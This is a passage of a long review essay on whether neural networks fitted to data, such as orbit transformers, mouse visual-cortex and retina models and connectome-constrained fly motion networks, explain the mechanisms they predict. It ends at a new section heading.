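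In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would go from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's laws. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The data listed the positions of the planets and the sun at intervals of either a week or six months. The simulation obeyed Newton's laws but left out the planets' slight pull on one another. To turn positions into symbols that a transformer can predict, the team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins.

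The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at how the network learned new tasks. A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess some patterns rather than others. A physicist predicting an unknown quantity from an orbit would guess that it depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the Newtonian state. The inductive-bias probe tests whether a network guesses the same way.

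The team made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the quantity to predict was a different weighted sum of the state variables. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means that they continued its training on the new task, and then gave all the copies the same new orbits. For any two orbits x and y, they could calculate how much the copies' answers differed:

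d(x, y) = average over all copies k of [m_k(x) − m_k(y)]²

Here m_k(x) is the answer that copy k gives for orbit x. If the network generalises from the Newtonian state, d should be small when two orbits have similar states and large when their states differ. For comparison, the team did the same with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. Unlike the oracle, the transformer gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar ones.

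Vafa and colleagues tested the network more directly by fine-tuning it to predict the force itself. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance r. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

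A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network given only positions can hardly infer it. To make the test fairer, the team rescaled the forces in the solar-system test so that the largest in each sequence was 1, and in the larger test they revealed two of the forces from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body's mass matters more, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law. It is less clear that the network contains five different laws, as the formulas might suggest. If its predictions were bad enough, no formula would fit them well, and the search could return a different one for every sample.

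Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what such networks learn instead when they trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the team fine-tuned one to reproduce the whole board, it often got the colour of some pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one. Training had rewarded the network only for distinctions that affect which move can come next. Similarly, a network can be rewarded for predicting a planet's position without needing to represent the force on the planet in a reusable form.

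### Kepler's method or Newton's?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argued that the network had encoded the force until fine-tuning erased it. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear mapping from the activity of its units to the force, a method known as linear probing. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the mapping's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After they fine-tuned the whole network, its predictions correlated at only 0.05 with the true force. A linear mapping from the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was much easier to recover linearly from the network's activity than from the positions alone.

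Internò and colleagues attribute the loss to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The network could reduce its error on these data without encoding speed and distance, and both became harder to decode from the units that had changed most. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, better than it fits Vafa and colleagues' larger test, in which the masses of the stars varied.

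Fine-tuning can also add knowledge that the original network lacked. In a simulation of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues found that none of their networks had learned to predict the explosion well, and linear probes could barely decode its energy (correlation about 0.2). Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71. A researcher who saw only the second number would have wrongly concluded that the original network had learned this physics.

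The orbit network's force was off by about 25% on average, and symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a 1/r² term plus a remainder. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the network uses the force to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection to probes. Researchers can often decode several descriptions of the state from the same activity, and decoding alone doesn't show which of them the network uses. To find out, someone would have to alter the activity that encodes the force and check whether the predicted orbit changes as Newton's law requires.

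Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead of the test. They pointed out that the original network treated the 7,000 bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, but small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors.

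The new networks predicted well, but the method they seemed to use depended on how many past positions they could see. Liu and colleagues probed them for the force and for the shape of the ellipse:

| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for decoding the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for decoding the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | higher | lower |

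The network with a short memory apparently calculates a force and uses it to predict the next step, as Newton would. The network with a long memory fits an ellipse to the orbit so far and continues along it, as Kepler would. The second method predicts better because a long record averages out noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore mean choosing the one further from the law that generated the data.

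The force in the short-memory network is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps Δt, the force divided by the planet's mass is close to a weighted sum of three successive positions:

F/m₁ ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

A network that predicts the next position accurately from only the last two has already carried out most of the calculation of the force. The restriction on its memory, rather than the data, pushed it towards Newton's method. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two, and they could probe for force because they knew to look for it. Neuroscientists who fit a network to the cortex lack this kind of prior knowledge. For reasons like these, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that networks meant for scientific discovery need a different design, centred on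 reusable mechanisms.

### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

The largest test of data fitting in vision so far comes from mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. The mice could run on a treadmill, but their heads were fixed in place.

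The model has four modules. One uses eye position to compute what the mouse sees of the screen, and another takes in the mouse's running and pupil size. Both pass their output to the core, a large network that processes the video over time. A readout module then predicts each neuron's activity with a linear mapping from the core's output at one point in the image. The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. To model a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three modules.

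The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation the noise allowed. With the shared core, the median for every new mouse exceeded 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of recording, while models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the explainable variation, so much of the neurons' activity remains unpredicted.

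Wang and colleagues trained the whole model only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. After 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, its median correlation for drifting stripes was above 0.55. The team also used the model to estimate each neuron's preferred angle and compared the estimates with measurements from the animal. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference was 4 degrees.

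Doing well on moving dots is better evidence than doing well on more of the same videos, because a model that had only learned regularities of natural film should do badly on the dots. But the orbit network also did well on solar systems it had never seen. In both cases the researchers changed the input and left the system intact. Silencing some neurons would be a different kind of test, and the mouse model was not built to predict the result.

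The model's parameters also carry information about anatomy. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, then sliced and imaged the tissue to reconstruct its cells and some 500 million synapses. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the recordings. The model assigns each neuron 512 readout weights, which they call a functional barcode because the weights summarise what the neuron responds to. A simple classifier given only this barcode identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (25% by guessing) and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (9% by guessing).

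The second result could have been an artefact. The cell types lie at different depths, and recordings get noisier with depth, so the classifier might have been using the noise to tell them apart. To check this, the team trained one classifier on depth alone and another on depth and the barcode. The one with the barcode did significantly better. Wang and colleagues also cite companion studies in which barcodes predicted features of some cells' dendrites and were better than the closeness of neurons' fibres at predicting which neurons form synapses with each other.

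These findings link what neurons respond to with their shape and connections, but the model is still not a model of the circuit. It predicts the responses of neurons in V1 and the higher areas from the output of the same core, so it has no V1 stage that passes signals to a stage for the next area. The recordings include only excitatory neurons, so no part of the model represents an inhibitory cell. By Kaplan and Craver's requirement, the model would not explain how the cortex produces its responses, even if it predicted every one of them.

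A model fitted to predict data is more useful for finding out what neurons encode than for explaining why encoding it is useful or how a circuit does it. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* separates these three questions. Researchers can use a predictive model to test millions of pictures on a simulated neuron and then try the best ones on the real cell. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers trained a network on V1 neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs, used it to generate new pictures, and showed these to the same neurons.

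The same study applied a foundation model to the MICrONS data and compared neurons' invariance, meaning how much a picture can change without changing a neuron's response. Neurons on the receiving side of a synapse were more invariant than those on the sending side, as expected if cells gain invariance by combining their inputs. The model made the comparison possible, but confirming the explanation would require altering the inputs and measuring the effect on invariance.

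### Predicting choices without reading the task

Data-fitted models of behaviour face the same difficulty. Centaur is a foundation model fitted to people's decisions in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts a participant's next choice from their earlier choices and a description of the task in ordinary language. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reports that Centaur outperforms classical cognitive models on new participants and works on task variations it has not seen. Fitting it to human choices also brought its internal activity closer to people's brain scans.

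Serre and Pavlick also describe evidence that Centaur sometimes predicts accurately without the information about the task. It can do this by relying on patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, someone who has pressed the left button nine times out of ten will probably press it again, whatever the buttons mean. People in an experiment choose on the basis of what they have been asked to do, so a model that succeeds without this information cannot be deciding as they do in those cases. A high score on such a task is therefore no evidence that Centaur uses the instructions when it has them, though the finding doesn't prove that it ignores them. Critics have also found well-known experiments in which its predictions often differ from what people do.

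### Opening up a model of the retina

Neuroscientists have made the most progress from fitted models towards mechanisms in the retina, a thin sheet of tissue whose cells they know well. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite the ganglion cells whose fibres run to the brain. Amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, modify the signals on the way. Some cells, called ON cells, respond when the light gets brighter, and others, called OFF cells, respond when it gets dimmer.

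In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues fitted convolutional networks to the responses of salamander ganglion cells during 50 minutes of natural images, which jittered to mimic small eye movements. The networks had three layers because retinal signals pass through at least three threshold-like stages. The first two layers each contained eight types of unit, repeated across the visual field. The networks predicted the ganglion cells' responses almost as accurately as the cells' own variability allows.

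The team then compared the networks' inner units with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells that they had recorded in other retinas. The networks had never received any data from such cells. For each cell, the team looked for the single unit whose activity matched it best, which is a much stricter test than the linear mapping that researchers fit for Brain-Score. The match was about as close as the best match between two of the recorded cells. Networks trained from different random starts also developed very similar units.

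The match is incomplete. A salamander's retina has more than 50 types of interneuron (the cells between the light-sensitive cells and the ganglion cells), but the network has only 16 types of unit. Most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, so the comparison covered only part of the population. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also do not claim that the first layer is made up of bipolar cells and the second of amacrine cells.

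To find out how a network of this kind produces its responses, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, reduced it to a few units in three steps. They began by calculating how much each first-layer unit contributes to a ganglion cell's response. They took a blank stimulus, raised it gradually to full strength, and added up the effect of each unit along the way. If r is the response, z_u is the summed input to unit u, and α rises from 0 (blank) to 1 (full strength), the contribution of the unit is:

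A_u = ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂z_u)(dz_u/dα) dα

The units' contributions add up exactly to the response. Suppose a ganglion cell's response is z₁ − z₂, or zero if that is negative, and the full stimulus gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1. The first unit then contributes 3 and the second contributes −1, which gives a response of 2.

The first layer has 8 types of unit at 36 × 36 positions, so this step produces 10,368 contributions, too many to interpret. In the second step, the team reduced that number by using the simplicity of physiologists' stimuli. When the whole screen flashes, all units of one type receive the same input, so the team could add their contributions together, leaving eight. For a moving bar, they could add the contributions of each type along the bar's length, leaving 288. Finally, they kept only the types with large contributions and built a small network from them.

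They applied this to four responses that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli and the network reproduced, although it was trained only on natural scenes. In three cases the reduced circuit agreed with an explanation researchers had already proposed. One example is that ganglion cells respond sooner to a larger change in brightness. In the reduced circuit, a fast OFF pathway excites the cell when the light dims, and a slower ON pathway then inhibits it. A larger change strengthens the inhibition, which cuts off the late part of the response and makes it peak earlier.

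The fourth case led to a new hypothesis. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time the next flash was due. The longer the interval between flashes, the later the burst. Earlier models had either failed to reproduce this shift in the burst's peak or relied on behaviour that recordings of bipolar cells did not show. Tanaka and colleagues' reduced circuit has one OFF pathway and two ON pathways. One ON pathway peaks early and adds up several past flashes, so it contributes most when flashes come quickly. The other peaks late and is affected only by the last flash. The early pathway makes the burst come sooner when flashes are rapid, and the late pathway dominates when they are slow.

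The reduced circuit partly answers Chirimuuta's complaint that nobody can see how a trained network works, since one can follow the circuit without a computer. But each circuit explains the response to only one simple stimulus, and its connection weights depend on that stimulus. The team could reduce thousands of contributions to eight because the stimuli were uniform in a way that natural scenes are not, and the team only outlines how one might deal with this difference.

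The reduced circuit also describes the network, so experiments are needed to test whether it describes the retina. Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, studied the response to a missing flash in mice and used strychnine to block the amacrine cells that signal with glycine. Without the drug, each extra 10 milliseconds between flashes delayed the burst by about 11 milliseconds in the 12 ganglion cells they analysed. With the drug, the cells still fired after the last flash, but the delay hardly changed with the interval.

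Ebert and colleagues explain the timing by an inhibitory synapse that weakens with use. Rapid flashes weaken the synapse more than slow ones do, so it delays the burst less. Their small mechanistic model with such a synapse reproduced the timing. It also predicted that the burst would be accurately timed only after enough flashes, which they confirmed in the retina. When they removed the synapse from the model, most of the shift in timing disappeared, although they also had to weaken another inhibitory input to imitate the drug.

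Tanaka and colleagues' hypothesis does not include a synapse of this kind. Its three pathways start from bipolar cells, and the timing comes from how quickly each pathway responds. The mouse experiment therefore counts against the idea that bipolar cells set the timing by themselves, but it did not test the hypothesis directly, because the network was fitted to salamander data. Inhibition could also help shape the response of a pathway that the network represents with a single unit. According to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells, researchers have not yet identified the cells responsible. Testing the three-pathway hypothesis would require finding salamander cells with the predicted early and late responses and silencing them separately.

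### Will better prediction lead to explanation?

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building much larger models of the brain in 2026. Some well-funded teams, it reports, are spending tens of millions of dollars because they expect more data to keep improving the models. In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain how the brain works, and whether that understanding requires a model of the body.

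The retina gives some support to the view that a model fitted to predict data can explain how a system works. A network fitted only to the retina's output developed units that resemble real interneurons, and taking it apart produced hypotheses that physiologists could have started from. The orbit networks, however, became better predictors by moving away from the law behind the data. The retina may also be an unusually favourable case, because its circuit is shallow and the team gave the network a similar number of stages. In the cortex, signals pass back and forth between areas, and far more circuits could produce the same responses.

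The mouse model shows why the body might matter. It uses running speed and pupil size to help predict neural activity, but it does not predict how that activity will make the mouse move, or how the movement will change what the mouse sees next. The mouse's head is fixed in front of a screen, so the researchers decide what appears. A freely moving animal uses vision to guide its movements, which in turn change what it sees. A model that covers only half of this loop cannot explain behaviour that depends on both halves.

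Serre and Pavlick think prediction can lead to understanding if researchers identify the computations inside a model that produce its predictions, relate them to theories of the brain or mind, and design experiments to test the connection. Even a model whose output was indistinguishable from a real brain's activity would not meet these conditions. They compare such a model to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately with a false theory of how they move.

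Interpretability research on language models gives an example of how this could work. Adding one pattern of activity to a language model can make it answer "good" with "bad", and adding another makes it answer with the Spanish word. The same patterns work for many words, so the model seems to represent a relation such as "opposite of" as a consistent direction in its activity. Neuroscientists could look for similar directions in recordings from people. Serre and Pavlick think this hypothesis would be worth testing because researchers would learn something even if the brain turned out to work differently.

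They are more doubtful that models will converge on the brain's mechanisms just by getting larger. More data and computing power reliably improve prediction, but a brain's circuits also depend on how they evolved and developed, and a model can predict the outcome without going through the same process. They suggest, among other things, starting with an architecture based on real biology and then studying how training changes it.

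## What does a wiring diagram add to a network trained on a task?

For part of the fruit fly's brain, researchers have already done much of what Serre and Pavlick recommend. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took a network's architecture from the fly's wiring and trained the remaining parameters on a task. Their model is a hybrid of a component-constrained model and a task-optimised network.

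For more than 60 years, physiologists have studied how flies see motion, so there are plenty of recordings to compare with such a model. A fly's eye has 700 to 900 facets, and the brain has a column of cells for each facet, with small variations between columns. As in the retina, some cells are ON cells and others are OFF cells. The best-known motion detectors are the T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the T5 cells, which respond to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. Their main input cells do not prefer any direction, so the preference must arise from how T4 and T5 cells combine their inputs.

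A connectome shows which cells could take part in a computation, but it isn't enough to simulate the circuit because it doesn't specify how quickly a cell responds or how strongly a single synapse acts. The team estimated these quantities by training the network on the task.

### From wiring to equations

When the team built the model, no complete wiring diagram of the fly's visual system was available. They combined partial reconstructions that included 1,801 neurons, used an algorithm to work out which column each neuron belonged to, and copied the resulting pattern across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Its equation for the voltage V of neuron i is:

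τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + R + Σ_j w_ij f(V_j) + e_i

w_ij = α σ N_ij

The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, R is its resting voltage, and f replaces negative values with zero. The term e_i is the light input, which only the light-sensitive cells receive. The connection w_ij from neuron j to neuron i is the product of N_ij, σ and α. N_ij is the number of synapses in the reconstruction. The sign σ is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one. The team took the signs from data on the cells' transmitters and receptors, but guessed them for a minority of cell types. The factor α is the unknown strength of one synapse.

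All neurons of one type share the same τ and R, and all connections between the same two types share the same α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five from Mi1 may be stronger or weaker than five from Mi9, another input to T4.

The equations treat one very large cell as two types, so training has to find 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 numbers in all. The 2,355 synapse counts and 604 signs stay fixed. If any neuron could connect to any other, there would be about 2.2 billion numbers to find. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that all columns are identical, which alone brings the total down to about 3 million. The best data on how much columns differ came from only seven columns, where synapse counts varied by about 10% between neighbours.

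For the task, the team used clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion at every point is available. A small decoder with 7,427 weights had to estimate this motion from the activity of 34 cell types. The decoder received the activity at only one moment, so the fly circuit had to compare successive frames. The team trained the circuit and decoder together, without using recordings of neurons.

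### How well the models matched the fly

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models from different random starts and tested them with the stimuli physiologists use. In their first analysis, the models' median response to flashes had the right ON or OFF preference for all 31 cell types whose preference was known. The models also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark ones, and that their input cells have no preferred direction. They report that the ten models that did the task best agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

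In the models, a bright edge moving in a T4 cell's preferred direction excites the cell quickly and inhibits it only after a delay. When the edge moves the other way, the inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. Some physiologists think real T4 cells also amplify their response to motion in the preferred direction beyond the sum of their inputs. According to the *Peer Review File*, the team at first reported both suppression and amplification in the models. A later analysis used the same method as one set of voltage recordings and, like those recordings, found only suppression. Although the team could inspect every part of the models, they had to choose the right comparison before they could tell which of the two mechanisms the models used.

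A referee also asked the team to silence cells in the model, as other researchers had done in flies in 2017. In both the flies and the models, silencing Mi1 abolished the T4 response, silencing Tm3 weakened it, and silencing Mi9 had no effect. Silencing Mi4 left a response in both, but in the models it lasted too long. The team knew the fly results in advance and used only models whose T4 cells had the right preferred direction. But they had not trained the models on the effects of silencing, so this is better evidence about the mechanism than another match to normal responses would be.

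The models did worse on T5. In many of them, T5 cells responded to moving bright edges too, and one of the four subtypes preferred them. The decoder relied mainly on T4, so a referee suspected that training did little to constrain T5's responses. If so, a model can do the task well and still be wrong about cells that contribute little to the decoder's output. The referee was still asking for an explanation in the last round of review.

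### Taking away the wiring or the task

At the referees' request, the team built nine sets of models that differed in which parameters came from the wiring data, from training or from chance. Different predictions turned out to depend on different information:

| Prediction about a cell | Wiring data needed | Motion task needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers light or dark flashes | Which cell types connect, and the signs | No |
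| Responds selectively to direction | Which individual cells connect | Yes |
| Which direction it prefers | Individual connections, synapse counts and signs | Yes |

The first prediction therefore follows almost entirely from the measured wiring. Models with the full wiring and random values for everything else still predicted the ON and OFF preferences correctly, so this success is no evidence that the motion task shaped the circuit. The same models predicted motion responses poorly. Models trained on the task also predicted the preferred directions poorly when the team withheld the individual connections, the counts or the signs, so the motion predictions depend on both the wiring and the assumed task.

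An ordinary convolutional network with 414,602 free parameters estimated motion more accurately than the fly models, but it has no unit that corresponds to a T4 cell, so researchers cannot compare it with the fly cell by cell. A closer comparison is a version of the fly model in which the team fixed only which cell types connect and left 11,593 parameters free. It did the task slightly better than the version with 734 free parameters. As with networks for object recognition, better performance did not mean a better match to the animal.

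The choice of task also mattered. Models trained to reproduce their own visual input instead of estimating motion predicted the cells' responses no better than models with random parameters. The team took this as support for choosing a task that matters to the animal. Researchers knew from decades of physiology that this circuit detects motion. If they didn't know a circuit's purpose, they would have to guess the task, and a wrong guess could cancel the benefit of training. The team tried only these two tasks, so it is unclear how close the guess has to be.

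Knowing the cell types mattered too. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type and the four T5 subtypes into another did little harm. But when the team sorted all cells into just three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the models did about as badly as random ones. The team estimates that a model of the whole fly brain, with about 130,000 neurons, would need only 38,835 free parameters. That estimate also depends on cell types, because it assumes that cells of each of some 4,200 types share their properties.

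The referees asked for controls, including a network with artificial wiring that has the same general statistics as the fly's. The team instead removed one kind of wiring data at a time. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more direct comparison, testing the fly model against a random network and a rewired one that keeps each neuron's number of connections. All three have the same numbers of neurons, connections and trainable parameters. Without such controls, an apparent advantage of the fly's particular circuit could come from general features that many circuits share, or from how researchers set the starting weights.

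### When trained models disagree

The 50 models had the same wiring and learned the same task, but some ended up with different mechanisms. T4c is the T4 subtype that responds most strongly to upward motion. It did so in one group of models (average task error 5.297), but in a second group it responded most strongly to downward motion (5.316), and in a third it had no preferred direction (5.357). The group with the correct direction had the lowest error, but it was only about 0.4% lower than that of the group with the direction reversed.

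The reversal came from two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, that inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In models that preferred the wrong direction, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A bright edge then inhibits the T4 cell from the wrong side, so the inhibition arrives too late to cancel the response when the edge moves in the wrong direction. Researchers who know how T4c responds in a real fly can discard the wrong models, and the remaining ones also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

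One referee called the need for such recordings a potentially serious limitation, because they may be hard to get in other circuits. The team replied that without the wiring there would be no hypotheses to choose between, and that a single measurement had been enough to choose between them. Both points are fair. The team also revised a sentence in the abstract that had credited the predictions to measurements of connectivity alone, adding a mention of a specified computation. Their explanation of how T4 works rests on the wiring and the task. Where they discarded models with the wrong direction, it also rests on a recording of T4.

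The most informative predictions are about cells that nobody had recorded. The team predicted that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion independently of T4 and T5. The models again differed, falling into four groups. In the group whose TmY3 inputs had the correct preferences for light and dark, TmY3 responded to bright edges moving downwards or from front to back. Two referees wanted an experiment to test this. The team, which had no laboratory to run one, replied that a colleague's unpublished recordings suggested motion selectivity but that the situation was more complex.

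### Why sparse connections help

If a connectome shows that two neurons do not connect, a network built from it cannot use a connection between them to solve the task. There are 16,384 possible connections between one layer of 128 neurons and another. If only 10% exist and researchers know which, training has to find only about 1,640 connection strengths, and fewer combinations of them can solve the task. In the fly model, 604 of the 4,225 possible pairings of cell types (14%) have a connection.

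Lappalainen and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial networks, where the right answer was known. They trained networks with six hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits and used them as stand-ins for brains. For each one, they trained a second network on the same task, giving it the first network's map of connections and their signs but not their strengths. They then measured how closely the responses of corresponding neurons agreed. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did.

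Sparseness was unnecessary when the second network also received rough connection strengths. With an error of up to 50% in each strength, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density. The fly model falls between these two cases because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, but not the strengths of different kinds of connection.

A referee objected that a low correlation in a dense network might not mean a different mechanism. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the wiring doesn't distinguish neurons within a layer, so training can give the same role to a different neuron. Comparing neurons by position would then be like comparing random pairs. The team dropped the fully connected case and replied that in all other cases the pattern of connections still identifies each neuron. They also withdrew a claim that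 networks of different density must compute differently, because they could not prove it. The objection may still explain part of the low correlation at 80% density, where neurons have similar connections and are nearly interchangeable.

### What the wiring leaves open

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of the problem that T4c illustrates. They study pairs of simulated networks. The "teacher" stands for a brain with a known connectome. The "student" has the same connections but not the teacher's cell properties, such as each neuron's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input). They record some of the teacher's neurons, adjust the student's cell properties until its matching neurons behave the same way, and check whether the student also predicts the neurons they did not record.

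In a 2024 talk, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that giving the student the right connections and task is often not enough to reproduce the teacher's activity. Recording a small number of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity (how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. Without the connectome, the student could not predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

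A made-up circuit shows why. Suppose the input to every neuron is a mixture of two shared signals, p and q, whose values depend on unknown cell properties. The connectome shows how many synapses each neuron receives from the cells that carry each signal. The task requires the circuit's output, p + q, to be 5. This would work with p = 3 and q = 2, but also with p = 1 and q = 4.

Now researchers record the input to two neurons. The first has three synapses for p and one for q, and its input is 11. The second has one for p and two for q, and its input is 7:

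3p + q = 11

p + 2q = 7

The only solution is p = 3 and q = 2. A third, unrecorded neuron with two synapses for p and five for q must then receive 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16. The same two recordings determine the input to every other neuron, whether the circuit has ten neurons or 10,000. With three shared signals, the researchers would need three recordings.

The choice of neurons also matters. A neuron with six synapses for p and two for q would receive 22, twice the input of the first, so recording it after the first would add nothing. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar use their theory to estimate which neurons are most worth recording. Knowing the task can also replace a recording. If the task requires p + q = 5, combining that with 3p + q = 11 gives the same answer. Without the connectome, nobody would know the synapse numbers, and recording the first two neurons would reveal nothing about the third.

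The example leaves out each neuron's gain and threshold, which the student needs in a real circuit to calculate the neuron's firing from its input. The student can infer these only from the neuron's effect on others, so they may remain uncertain if the neuron has little effect on the recorded ones.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the theory on several simulated teachers, two of which used real fly connectomes: the larva's circuit for controlling its muscles and the adult's circuit for tracking its heading. In both, the student predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones. But the student differed from its teacher only in its cell properties. A real brain also has influences that such a student lacks, including direct electrical connections and chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The experiments therefore show how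 far recordings can make up for unknown parameters, but not what happens when the equations themselves are wrong.

### Other ways to tie a network to real cells

Researchers can also infer a likely function from the pattern of connections in a connectome, without training a network. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's wiring to work out which parts of an image should drive six cell types. He predicted that these cells encode the orientation of lines and edges as part of a circuit for seeing shapes. Physiologists can test the prediction by recording from the cells.

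Seung had a fuller wiring diagram than Lappalainen's team. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* completes the list of cell types that lie wholly within the fly's optic lobe. It also at least doubles the number of types in some known families, including the Tm family. Several Tm types feed T4 and T5. A referee noted that the new catalogue also classifies some TmY cells differently. With the fuller diagram, future versions of the motion model can use measured connections instead of copied columns.

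*Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* matched a network's units to fly neurons by intervention instead of wiring. The researchers silenced different types of cell that male flies use in courtship, then trained a network on the flies' behaviour, switching off the corresponding unit for each silenced type. They never gave the network any neural data. When they later recorded five of these cell types, the network's predictions largely matched the responses to artificial stimuli. The silencing experiments showed what the animal does differently without a cell, which a connectome does not show.

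*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks based on the wiring of the mouse visual cortex in the MICrONS data. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without that wiring. This suggests that the wiring helps networks learn, but not that they work like the cortex.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues used a more relevant test in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They fitted recurrent networks to recordings, then tested how well they predicted the effects of using light to change the activity of chosen neurons. The training data included no such interventions. Standard networks predicted the effects poorly, but some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons with realistic connections between them, improved the predictions. These constraints came from general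 knowledge of the cortex, so information about the parts can help a model predict interventions even without a complete connectome.

A model's predicted response to an intervention can still depend on unmeasured parameters. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that, with the wiring fixed, cells with very different properties can behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance. *ApproxBrain* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter standard for claims that a set of neurons is sufficient for a function. Such a claim should hold across the whole plausible range of the unknown parameters, and researchers should report both the worst case and the average. The paper also recommends silencing neurons in combination as well as one at a time.

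## When does a model built on real wiring show how an animal moves?

A connectome leaves most properties of the cells unmeasured, and the fly motion-vision team estimated them by training. Researchers can instead draw the unknown values at random and trust only the results that recur across draws. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, did this for the circuits that move a fruit fly's legs. Three members of their team later helped connect a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and train the combination to walk. This worm-fly model walks far more convincingly than the leg-circuit model, but its builders call it scientifically meaningless.

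### A whole brain without training

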